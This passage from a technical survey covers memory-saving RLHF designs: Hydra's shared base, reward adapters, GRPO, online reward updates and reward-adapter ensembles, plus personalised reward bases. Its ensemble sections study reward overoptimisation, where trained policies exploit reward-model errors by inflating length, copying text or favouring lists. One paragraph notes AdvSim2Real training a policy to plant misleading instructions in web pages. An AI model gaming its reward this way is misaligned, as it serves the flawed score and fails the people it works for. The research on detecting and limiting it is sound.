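Hydra cut model memory by 70%, but its total memory use was slightly higher than LoRA-PPO's because Santacroce and colleagues chose to use the freed memory for larger batches. The larger batches account for most of the speedup. The GPU reads all the model's weights to generate a token for one response, and with a batch of four, the same read produces a token for each of the four responses. Inference became 3.5 times as fast with a batch four times as large, while updating the adapters took about as long as before. A team with enough memory to run LoRA-PPO at batch size 4 would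 probably get much of the same speedup without Hydra.

Longer sequences increase the advantage because their activations need more memory. At 2,048 tokens, LoRA-PPO no longer fitted on the GPUs. Santacroce and colleagues did not run PPO with full fine-tuning, but estimated from measurements on a smaller model that it would need 220 GB per GPU.

### Quality of the trained policies

GPT-4 judged the policies by comparing pairs of their responses. Each figure below is a method's average win rate against the other four methods across four datasets for Llama 7B and two for OPT 1.3B, an older Meta model. Ties count as half a win, so 50% is average.

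| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Joint training only | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Joined Hydra | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Hydra | 55.5 | 52.3 |

On Llama 7B, joint training did not hurt performance on average, and Hydra scored 4.8 points higher than LoRA-PPO. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that the jointly trained model was better at judging responses, which gave PPO a better reward signal.

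Hydra and LoRA-PPO are closer in direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred Hydra by 47.6% to 40.0% on general instructions and by 51.8% to 36.8% on StackExchange questions. The two were nearly level on a mixture of chatbot datasets, at 42.8% and 42.6%, and LoRA-PPO won on Reddit summaries by 42.6% to 36.8%. With ties counted as half a win, Hydra won about 52% overall. The published average includes a 61.6% win rate for Hydra on summaries, but the paper's pairwise results give 55.9%. Using the pairwise results for both methods reduces Hydra's lead in the average from 4.8 points to 3.1.

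Much of that lead comes from StackExchange, where LoRA-PPO learned to repeat its answers despite several attempts to prevent it. Hydra did not, possibly because it had a better reward model, but PPO is unstable enough that different training settings could also explain the difference. GPT-4 alone judged most comparisons, and Santacroce and colleagues suspect that PPO made the summaries longer, which can sway a model judge. The results are good evidence that one base can support a working PPO run at this size, but weaker evidence that sharing it improves the policy.

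OPT 1.3B did worse with Hydra than with LoRA-PPO. Joint training alone lowered its win rate from 49.1% to 43.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 52.3%, still below LoRA-PPO's 56.6%. Hydra matched LoRA-PPO on one of the two datasets and lost on the other, 33.6% to 52.0%. Santacroce and colleagues think the smaller model may have lacked the capacity to learn both tasks. If so, Dynamic LoRA would be the safer choice for small models, since it keeps the reward model separate and still halves the number of copies of the base model.

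Joined Hydra failed in a different way. On Llama 7B it scored 46.5%, below the 48.5% of the model it started from, and it took several attempts to find settings that would train at all. The policy and value model have different objectives but update the same low-rank matrices in this version, so an update that improves the value estimate can also change the text the policy generates. The two heads in the first stage also shared weights without this problem, but they were trained on a fixed dataset, whereas in PPO the value model's target changes whenever the policy changes. Joined Hydra beat full Hydra on the chatbot data but fell to 40.4% on StackExchange.

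Sharing a base also makes the reward model as large as the policy. Hydra gets this larger reward model with little extra training, but it would save much less memory compared with a setup like OpenAI's, where the reward model was far smaller than the policy.

### Hugging Face's version with a reward adapter

Hugging Face's *Multi Adapter RL (MARL)*, a page in the documentation for its TRL library, describes a way to share one base in which the reward model is an adapter. The user

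1. fine-tunes a language model on the target kind of text
2. trains a reward adapter on that model
3. attaches a new policy adapter to the same model and runs PPO.

During PPO, the program switches to the reward adapter to score the responses and then returns to the policy adapter. If the base has several policy adapters, the user names the one to return to. The base can be stored at 4 or 8 bits per weight while the adapters stay at 32 bits. At 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter example shrinks from 13.5 GB to about 3.4 GB.

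The last two steps must use the same base weights, not just the same architecture, because training fits the reward adapter's correction, AB, to one particular W. On a differently trained W, the adapter might load without an error but give unreliable scores.

Hydra requires a single dataset, but this arrangement lets developers train the language model and the reward adapter on different data. They can also replace the reward adapter without changing the base model's outputs. However, computing the reward requires a separate pass through the network. TRL also attaches the value head to the policy model, so the policy and the value estimate appear to share an adapter, much as in Joined Hydra.

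Hugging Face labels the feature experimental and says it did not test whether training converges. A reworded version of this warning was still in Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft with trl to finetune 8-bit models* in November 2025. There are no win rates to compare with Microsoft's.

The feature probably no longer works with TRL's main PPO code. *Major and breaking changes*, the notes for a November 2024 release, gives PPOTrainer as the replacement for the name PPOv2Trainer, so PPOTrainer now refers to newer code. By July 2026, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* placed this code in the library's experimental section and listed the reward model and the value model as separate inputs, with no option for a reward adapter. TRL can still train a reward model as an adapter, and Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a 2026 copy of the documentation, explains how to save the reward head with it. But anyone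 who wants that adapter to share the policy's base model during PPO would probably have to write the code to switch adapters.

### GRPO and current libraries

Many training runs no longer have four roles to fit into memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024, does without the value model. It generates several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

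advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first response more probable and the last two less probable. Computing advantages this way saves the memory a value model would need, but the policy has to generate several responses to every prompt.

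AgileRL is an open-source library that trains policy and value adapters together. Its documentation, *LLM Proximal Policy Optimization (LLM PPO)*, describes the trade-offs of using a value model. A value model can adjust its estimate to each situation and doesn't need a group of responses, but it requires an extra adapter, and its estimates are biased until it has caught up with the policy. AgileRL can train only the value adapter for the first steps of a run to reduce this bias.

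If a program checks the answers, as in much mathematics and code training, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model, so one base model and one adapter are enough. Switching the adapter off to get the reference model has also become common in other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it still compares the policy with a reference. According to Mintlify's *peft integration*, TRL users need not supply a reference model when they train an adapter with DPO.

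The February 2026 version of *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, a guide to another open-source library called verl, covers adapters for both PPO and GRPO. The library's settings group the policy and the reference under one model, so the base model can serve as the reference when the adapter is off. One example trains Qwen2.5-72B with a rank-32 adapter on eight 80 GB GPUs. One copy of that model takes about 145 GB at 16 bits. Full fine-tuning, at 16 GB per billion parameters, would need about 1,160 GB, well over the 640 GB available.

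Even so, these libraries usually keep more than one copy of the base, because they generate text with a separate program, such as vLLM, that loads its own. By default, AgileRL moves the training copy to ordinary memory while the policy generates, so the GPU never has to hold both. After each update, the library must also send the new weights to the generation program. verl can send only the adapter, which would be 17 MB for the rank-8 example, or merge it into the base first and send all 13.5 GB. Merging makes generation faster, but according to verl it lengthens transfers and may reduce precision.

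Switching the adapter off recovers only the model the run started from. In *Safe RLHF*, each round used the previous round's final policy as its reference, and with LoRA that policy is the base plus an earlier adapter. AgileRL can therefore keep a separate reference adapter and copy the policy adapter onto it at set intervals. This takes memory for one more small adapter instead of another base model. Similarly, if supervised fine-tuning also produced an adapter, switching off all adapters goes back too far, to the model before supervised training. The developer can avoid this by merging that adapter into the base or keeping it as the reference.

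*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate adapters on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for three policies. One writes practice tasks for a web agent, another plants misleading instructions in web pages, and the third is the agent itself. A penalty keeps each policy close to the base model with the adapter turned off, so a single 8 GB copy of the weights could support all three policies and their common reference. Training needs no value model because it compares responses within groups, as GRPO does. The rewards depend on verdicts from a separate 27-billion-parameter judge, which does not share these weights.

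### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can update the reward model during a run to keep its scores reliable as the policy's responses change. This is difficult in Hydra because its reward model and reference model use the same weights. Retraining those weights would change both the reference and the base model that both adapters use. A separate reward adapter can be retrained without changing the reference or the base.

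Updating a reward adapter appears to need little extra memory or time. A rank-8 adapter needs about 0.13 GB for its weights and training records, plus memory for activations. In Microsoft's test, updating the policy and value adapters together took 1.59 of Hydra's 6.47 seconds per sample. If a reward adapter took half as long, updating it on every sample would add about 0.8 seconds, or 12%.

Labels are likely to cost more than training. To correct the reward model where its scores have become wrong, somebody has to compare new responses from the current policy. An adapter lowers the cost of training on those comparisons but not the cost of collecting them.

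*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tests R2M, a method for updating the reward model without new labels. R2M freezes the language model inside the reward model and trains only a new attention module and the reward head. The module combines the reward model's own state with the policy's internal states for the same response. At each training step, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as the preferred and rejected responses. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss, with an extra term that pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart.

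The researchers also tested a simpler version that updates only the reward head and does not use the policy's states. The table gives win rates with a fixed reward model, with head-only updates and with R2M. The dialogue figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. The summary figures are not corrected for length.

| Task and policy | Algorithm | Fixed | Head only | R2M |
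|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 22.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | RLOO | 21.9 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | GRPO | 29.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | RLOO | 28.4 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | GRPO | 75.2 | 67.0 | 81.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | RLOO | 75.3 | 66.9 | 81.6 |

RLOO is closely related to GRPO and compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Head-only updates raised the win rate by 0.8 to 2.6 points in dialogue but lowered it by more than 8 points in summarisation. The paper's discussion describes these updates as an improvement on a fixed reward model, which is true only for dialogue.

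An obvious weakness is that the reward model generates its own labels. If it ranks a bad response first, the update treats that ranking as correct and widens the gap. The head-only version has no other information, but R2M also uses the policy's states, which seem to matter. When the researchers replaced the states with random noise, the Llama 3 policy trained with RLOO scored 25.4, below the 28.4 it reached with a fixed reward model. R2M's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% in the run with Qwen and 78.6% in the run with Llama. However, the reward score now depends on the internal states of the policy being trained, so the two models could share errors.

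R2M trains an attention module on top of the frozen reward model, rather than a LoRA adapter inside it. The module has about 34 million weights when the policy and the reward model are both 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with about 21 million for a rank-8 LoRA adapter on every matrix in the 32 layers of such a model. Because it sits on top, the module takes less compute to update than a LoRA adapter would, but it cannot change the reward model's own features. R2M is therefore encouraging evidence for small, frequent updates, but the case for a LoRA reward adapter trained on fresh human labels still rests mainly on the cost estimate.

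Changing the reward model partway through a run can also shift the scale of its scores, since a reward has no natural zero. If every score rises by 1, a value model trained on the old scores will underestimate the expected reward until it adjusts, so PPO will treat ordinary responses as better than expected. GRPO and RLOO avoid this because they compare only responses scored at the same step, so a uniform shift cancels out. If an update doubles every score, GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation, but RLOO's advantages double.

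## Ensembles of reward adapters

Developers can train an ensemble, or group, of reward models at the start of a run instead of correcting a single model during it. They score each response with every model and lower the reward when the scores disagree. If the models are adapters on one base, five take little more memory than one, but each still needs its own pass over the text.

### Why disagreement can warn of overoptimisation

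In overoptimisation, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. To observe this without paying people to judge thousands of responses, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the preference pairs, smaller reward models train on those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller models. Researchers then treat the gold model's score as the true quality of a response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion.

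Their ensembles contained five reward models trained on identical data. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the examples. Such models tend to agree on familiar text, where the training comparisons determine which response should score higher. On unfamiliar text the comparisons may not determine this, so the result can depend on the seed. Wide disagreement therefore suggests that a score depends on chance features of training, and that a high score may be an error.

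### The uncertainty penalty

A simple way to use the disagreement is to subtract it from the average score:

penalised reward = mean of the scores − β · standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 3.5, 0.5, 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

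Response B has the higher mean reward but the lower penalised reward once β exceeds about 0.2. The standard deviations here are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of models, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods. Dividing by the number of models instead gives B a penalised reward of 1.0, which is still lower than A's.

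Other rules can produce different winners from the same scores. Taking the lowest score favours A, by 1.9 to 0.5, while the median favours B, by 2.9 to 2.0, because it does not depend on how low B's outlying score is.

All these rules need the reward models to share a common zero, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. If one model always scores responses 2 points higher than another, the standard deviation of their scores is 1.4 even though they agree on every preference. The extra loss term that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to keep scores near zero addresses this problem. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

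Coste and colleagues compared the plain mean of the ensemble's scores with two cautious rules, the lowest score and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n up to 12,500. With clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimisation and ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models. When they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain reached about 75%, but of the three rules, only the plain mean overoptimised.

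Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

### UP-RLHF and its diverse adapters

Coste and colleagues fine-tuned every reward model in full. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, instead used five LoRA adapters on one base. Their method, UP-RLHF, adds an uncertainty penalty because the KL penalty can fail on individual responses. If the policy gives a poor response half the probability that the reference model gives it, the log of the ratio is −0.69, so the KL penalty becomes a small bonus and does not offset the error of a reward model that overrates the response. UP-RLHF squares the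 log ratio, which prevents the bonus, and subtracts a multiple of the adapters' disagreement from the reward. It measures disagreement relative to the average over earlier samples, so a response loses reward only when the adapters disagree about it more than usual.

Ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor estimates of uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues suspected that the adapters were too similar, since each learns only a small change to the same weights. They therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters apart. An adapter's A matrix determines which weighted sums of the input it uses. UP-RLHF joins the five A matrices into one and maximises

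diversity = nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm is the sum of the joined matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is a practical substitute for the matrix's rank, which is very hard to maximise directly. For two rank-1 adapters, each A matrix is a single vector. If both vectors have length 1 and point the same way, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the ratio rises to 1.41.

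However, adapters that use different weighted sums can still produce the same result, because the B matrices and reward heads then transform those sums. Large random matrices are also already nearly orthogonal at initialization, so the term probably works mainly by preventing training from making the adapters more alike.

Another doubt is that the ranking loss, as printed, applies to the average of the five scores, not to each adapter's score. Two adapters could then disagree about a familiar pair without increasing the loss, provided their errors cancelled out. Some of the measured disagreement might therefore be unrelated to unfamiliar text.

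The diversity term improved held-out accuracy only for the larger model. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for an ensemble trained with the diversity term. On an OPT model with about 350 million parameters, both ensembles reached 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for full fine-tuning.

The uncertainty estimates differed more clearly. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the ordinary ensemble's disagreement rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50. Beyond that, it was little help in telling good responses from those of overoptimised policies, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's disagreement rose gradually over the whole range, which makes it more useful as a warning of overoptimisation.

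The main gold-reward experiment trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. A 6-billion-parameter gold model had relabelled all the preference data, so its labels were correct by definition. A policy trained on the mean score of the diverse adapters still overoptimised significantly. Adding the uncertainty penalty stopped this across four random seeds. The penalty also lowered the ensemble's score while raising the gold score, as one would expect if some of the lost reward had been error. Zhai and colleagues caution that the penalty may also discourage good but unusual responses.

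UP-RLHF reached a higher gold score than ordinary RLHF with one fully fine-tuned reward model. It did so again in a question-answering experiment with Llama 2 7B, but that evidence is weaker because the preference labels came from people and the "gold" model was a 3-billion-parameter judge, smaller than the reward model it was used to check. The ablation removed only the penalty, so it supports the penalty more directly than the diversity term.

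### Separate heads, adapters and new labels

An ensemble can take even less memory and compute if its members share everything except their reward heads. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with a LoRA ensemble, using three members and Llama 7B. For best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three independent reward models, and both beat separate heads. Under PPO, three independent models did not fit in memory, and the LoRA ensemble gave the best win rates. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the separate heads 4.20 ± 0.10, so the difference could be noise.

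Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the whole network, a compute-intensive step, before training their LoRA ensemble, because adapters trained directly on the instruction-following model performed poorly. They used one set of preferences for the fine-tuning and another for the adapters. The three adapters still shared a base, but it was no longer the policy's base, so a developer who followed this method would lose the saving that Hydra-RLHF gets from using a single base. Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward adapters on PaLM 2 without this step, so the requirement may depend on the model or the training settings.

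Zhang and colleagues also found that subtracting the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone. This differs from the UP-RLHF result, but the two experiments used different models, data and measures. In the best-of-n tests by Coste and colleagues, the mean alone failed only when the labels were noisy, which suggests that how much a penalty helps depends on how many errors the policy can find.

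Disagreement can also show which responses need new labels. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, trained a policy on the mean score of three reward adapters and recorded every response. Their method, UGDA, then

1. keeps the half of the responses with the most disagreement
2. keeps the half of those that seem most useful for training, judged by comparing their gradients with those of validation examples
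3. asks GPT-4 to rate the remaining quarter from 1 to 5
4. converts each rating to the adapter's own scale and retrains the adapters on the result.

A new policy then trains against the updated adapters. The policy had 7 billion parameters throughout. The table gives the average score from a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, and the penalty rows are for versions without relabelled data.

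| Method | Helpful, 2B reward | Harmless, 2B reward | Helpful, 7B reward | Harmless, 7B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation penalty | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Variance penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| UGDA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With the 2-billion-parameter reward model, neither penalty beat plain PPO, and PPO barely improved on the supervised model, which scored 0.62 and 0.58. A penalty can make a policy avoid doubtful responses, but it doesn't provide information about which of those responses are good. GPT-4's ratings supplied that information, and the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness rose from 62.3% to 69.3%. Some of UGDA's advantage therefore comes from a stronger labeller. The selection method also contributed, since leaving out either its disagreement step or its gradient step lowered the policy's score.

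### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty under the same conditions:

- a LoRA ensemble of eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own head
- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen base
- a single Bayesian linear head on a frozen base, which is less certain when a response's features differ from those in the training data
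- a model trained with DPO that produces 20 scores by randomly switching off parts of its final internal state.

The researchers started from two families of base models. Qwen3 models are general language models, which they tested at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

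Each method gives a score and a range around it. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. In the example above, with a range of one standard deviation on each side, A runs from 1.9 to 2.1 and B from 0.7 to 3.9, so the preference for B is not confident. *RewardUQ* ranks the methods with a formula that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

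score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, 400 of them confidently, and is confident in 40 of its 200 errors, its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37. If it were confident in 100 of its errors, the score would fall to 0.20.

The Bayesian head had the best score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets. The base model mattered more than the method. The LoRA ensemble and the DPO method did better than the frozen-feature methods when training started from the general Qwen3 models. Starting from a Skywork model helped the frozen-feature methods most, since its features were already suited to judging responses. A developer with a good reward model may therefore get useful uncertainty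 estimates from a new head without training adapters.

The LoRA results extend only to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required, and *RewardUQ* did not train any policies. RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model gets wrong. A method could rank well on the benchmark and still flag few of these errors during training.

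### Errors that every adapter shares

Disagreement within an ensemble can expose an error only if some members don't make it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

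The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar text. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed when one model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. That model scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored the choice 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. Models that shared pretraining with the first model therefore also shared some of its overestimate.

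The next table compares a single reward model with two kinds of five-member ensemble: fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share their pretraining, and pretraining ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately. The figures are percentage win rates against the original supervised model when the mean score is used to choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

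| Task and reward-model size | Single | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The fine-tuning ensembles achieved about 40% of the pretraining ensembles' improvement on summaries and 50 to 70% on helpfulness. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so the researchers also used PaLM 2 to judge the largest models. In its ratings, the pretraining ensemble was still better on summaries, but the ensembles did not differ significantly on helpfulness.

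The results were more mixed with reinforcement learning. With the weakest KL penalty and 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries scored 1.73 with a single reward model, 2.36 with a fine-tuning ensemble and 2.37 with a pretraining ensemble, so varying the pretraining as well added almost nothing. With the smallest reward models, the scores were −1.78, −1.31 and −0.82 respectively. A stronger KL penalty raised all three to about −0.4, which shows that the policy had overoptimised even against the pretraining ensemble.

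The pretraining ensembles did not prevent bad habits that all their members scored highly. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from the training data.

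A standard formula shows why adding members doesn't solve the problem. If each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and 100 models only to 0.505σ². The uncertainty penalty does not correct for the error the models share either. Suppose a list should score 2.0, but all three reward models overrate it by about 2 points, giving 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9. The standard deviation is still 0.1, so the penalised reward is 3.9, and the list beats both responses in the earlier example.

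This is a serious objection to ensembles of reward adapters because adapters on one base share its pretraining, so they can only form a fine-tuning ensemble. The T5 reward models were fully fine-tuned, and adapters may be even more alike than those models because they change the base less. However, the experiment used models that are small by current standards, and the helpfulness and reinforcement-learning results suggest that fine-tuning differences can sometimes provide most of the benefit.

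### Ways to make adapters differ

The diversity term in UP-RLHF directly addresses this objection. It made the warning signal more gradual and raised accuracy by one point on Llama 2 7B. But it can only make the adapters differ in how they use the base model's features. If every base feature that separates good answers from bad ones also responds to lists, diverse adapters may still all prefer lists. Zhai and colleagues did not compare their ensemble with one built from separately pretrained models.

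A higher rank would let each adapter depart further from the base. However, full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and the fully fine-tuned T5 models still shared errors when they shared pretraining. Raising the rank might therefore make an adapter ensemble as good as a fine-tuning ensemble, but there is little reason to expect it to match an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. *RewardUQ* kept the rank at 16, so it provides no evidence on this.

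Training adapters on different data could make them differ more. Li and colleagues' two reward heads, trained this way, differed in how well they judged hallucinations. But splitting 60,000 preference pairs among five adapters leaves only 12,000 for each. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data because training on less raised the validation loss and hurt performance. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that reward models that share pretraining remain too similar even when trained on separate preference data.

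New labels can correct an error that all the adapters share, provided the labeller does not make the same error. UGDA's selection method is poorly suited to finding shared errors because it discards the half of the responses with the least disagreement, which is where these errors would usually fall. Labelling a random sample of high-scoring responses, regardless of disagreement, would give a better chance of finding them.

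Another option is to divide the adapters between two or three base models with different pretraining. Two 7-billion-parameter bases take up 27 GB at 16 bits, compared with about 68 GB for five full reward models, and the ensemble would no longer depend on a single set of pretrained features. Developers can also combine reward models into one to save computation, as *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes for a reward model made of several expert networks. The combined model may be more robust than its parts, but it returns a single score, so developers can no longer measure disagreement between the parts.

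## Reward modules for different users and goals

Some disagreement between people reflects real differences in taste or values, whereas disagreement among the adapters in an ensemble is a sign of possible error, because they all learn the same preferences. To respect people's differences, a developer can give each user a separate reward module on the shared base. The module can be as large as a full adapter or as small as a few numbers.

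### Opposite preferences in one reward model

Suppose one user always prefers brief answers, another always prefers detailed ones, and each labels the same pair once. Let Δ be the brief answer's score minus the detailed answer's score. The Bradley–Terry loss for the two labels is

−log sigmoid(Δ) − log sigmoid(−Δ)

which is lowest at Δ = 0. The reward model therefore scores the two answers equally, and a policy trained on it learns nothing about either user's taste. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe the same problem with users who prefer formal and casual replies.

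If the first user supplies three times as many labels, the best Δ rises to log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward model predicts a 75% preference for the brief answer, which matches the proportion of labels. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer, so the policy will tend to be brief with both users, and the second user's labels will have almost no effect on the answers that user gets.

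### From one adapter per user to ten weights

The most flexible remedy is to train a LoRA reward adapter for every user. Servers such as S-LoRA can hold thousands of adapters, but a million rank-8 adapters of 17 MB each would take up 17 TB. Scarce data is a bigger problem than storage. Each adapter has 8.4 million weights, and a user who labels four pairs provides at most four bits of information for setting them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that training separate parameters from scratch on so little feedback inevitably overfits.

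Users can share part of the adapter instead. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies LoRA to all the personal reward functions together, so that users with little data can benefit from structure the users have in common. One can picture this as combining every user's correction matrix into one large matrix and factorising it. All users then have the same A matrix, and each has a separate B. For square weight matrices, this halves the storage per user, so a million users need about 8.4 TB.

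A much smaller design keeps only a few numbers for each user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a frozen reward model and train a shared set of scoring directions, called a reward basis. Each user has a weight for every direction, and the probability that user u prefers response y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred) = sigmoid( (e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻)) · V · w_u )

Here e is the list of features that the frozen model computes for a response, V is the shared basis, and w_u is the user's list of weights. With 4,096 features and ten basis directions, V has 40,960 weights and w_u has ten. At four bytes per weight, the lists for a million users take up 40 MB.

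Suppose there are two directions, and y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻ on the first and 1 point lower on the second. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted difference in score is 1.4 and the predicted probability of preferring y⁺ is 80%. Reversing the weights changes the difference to −0.4 and the probability to 40%.

LoRe learns the basis and the weights together from one group of users. It divides each user's loss by the number of pairs that user labelled, so that every user counts equally. For a new user, it freezes the basis and fits only the weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of weighted sum and report that about ten responses from a new user are enough to fit that user's weights.

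Scoring also takes little compute, because all users share one pass through the base model and each user's score then needs only ten multiplications. Separate LoRA adapters would need a pass for every user.

LoRe represents every user's preferences as a mixture of shared directions. If nobody in the original group cared about British spelling, for example, the shared directions may not include one for it, and then no choice of weights can express that preference. A personal adapter could learn it, given enough labels. LoRe also requires the weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1, so it needs two opposite directions to represent two users who disagree about length.

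### Accuracy on PRISM and Reddit summaries

Two datasets record which person gave each label. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on live conversations with 21 language models. After removing the least active users, Bose and colleagues had 643 people to train the basis and 643 unseen people to test adaptation, with about four training examples each. The Reddit TL;DR summary data have far fewer people and far more labels. Bose and colleagues used 20 workers for training, with 100 or 150 pairs each, and 20 unseen workers with 50 pairs each.

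Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe ranked 71.0% of held-out pairs correctly on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model trained on everyone's labels. For unseen users, the figures were 71.0% and 61.0%. On the summaries, with 150 pairs per worker, LoRe scored 66.5% and the single model 63.7%.

These figures are no longer reliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the published code, which stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a Python list. The model could therefore identify the rejected response by its extra brackets and quotation marks, regardless of its content. Correcting the format cut held-out accuracy in their runs from about 98% to 59%. They say the LoRe researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published results.

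Two other groups have since compared LoRe with a single reward model and with their own methods. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, learns starting weights from which one training step on a user's few labels should improve predictions of that user's other labels. It also puts more emphasis on users whose preferences are hard to predict. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, represents each user as a probability distribution, which is wider when the user has given few or inconsistent labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the results for summaries use 150 pairs per training worker.

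| Base model and method | PRISM, all users | PRISM, unseen | Summaries, all users | Summaries, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
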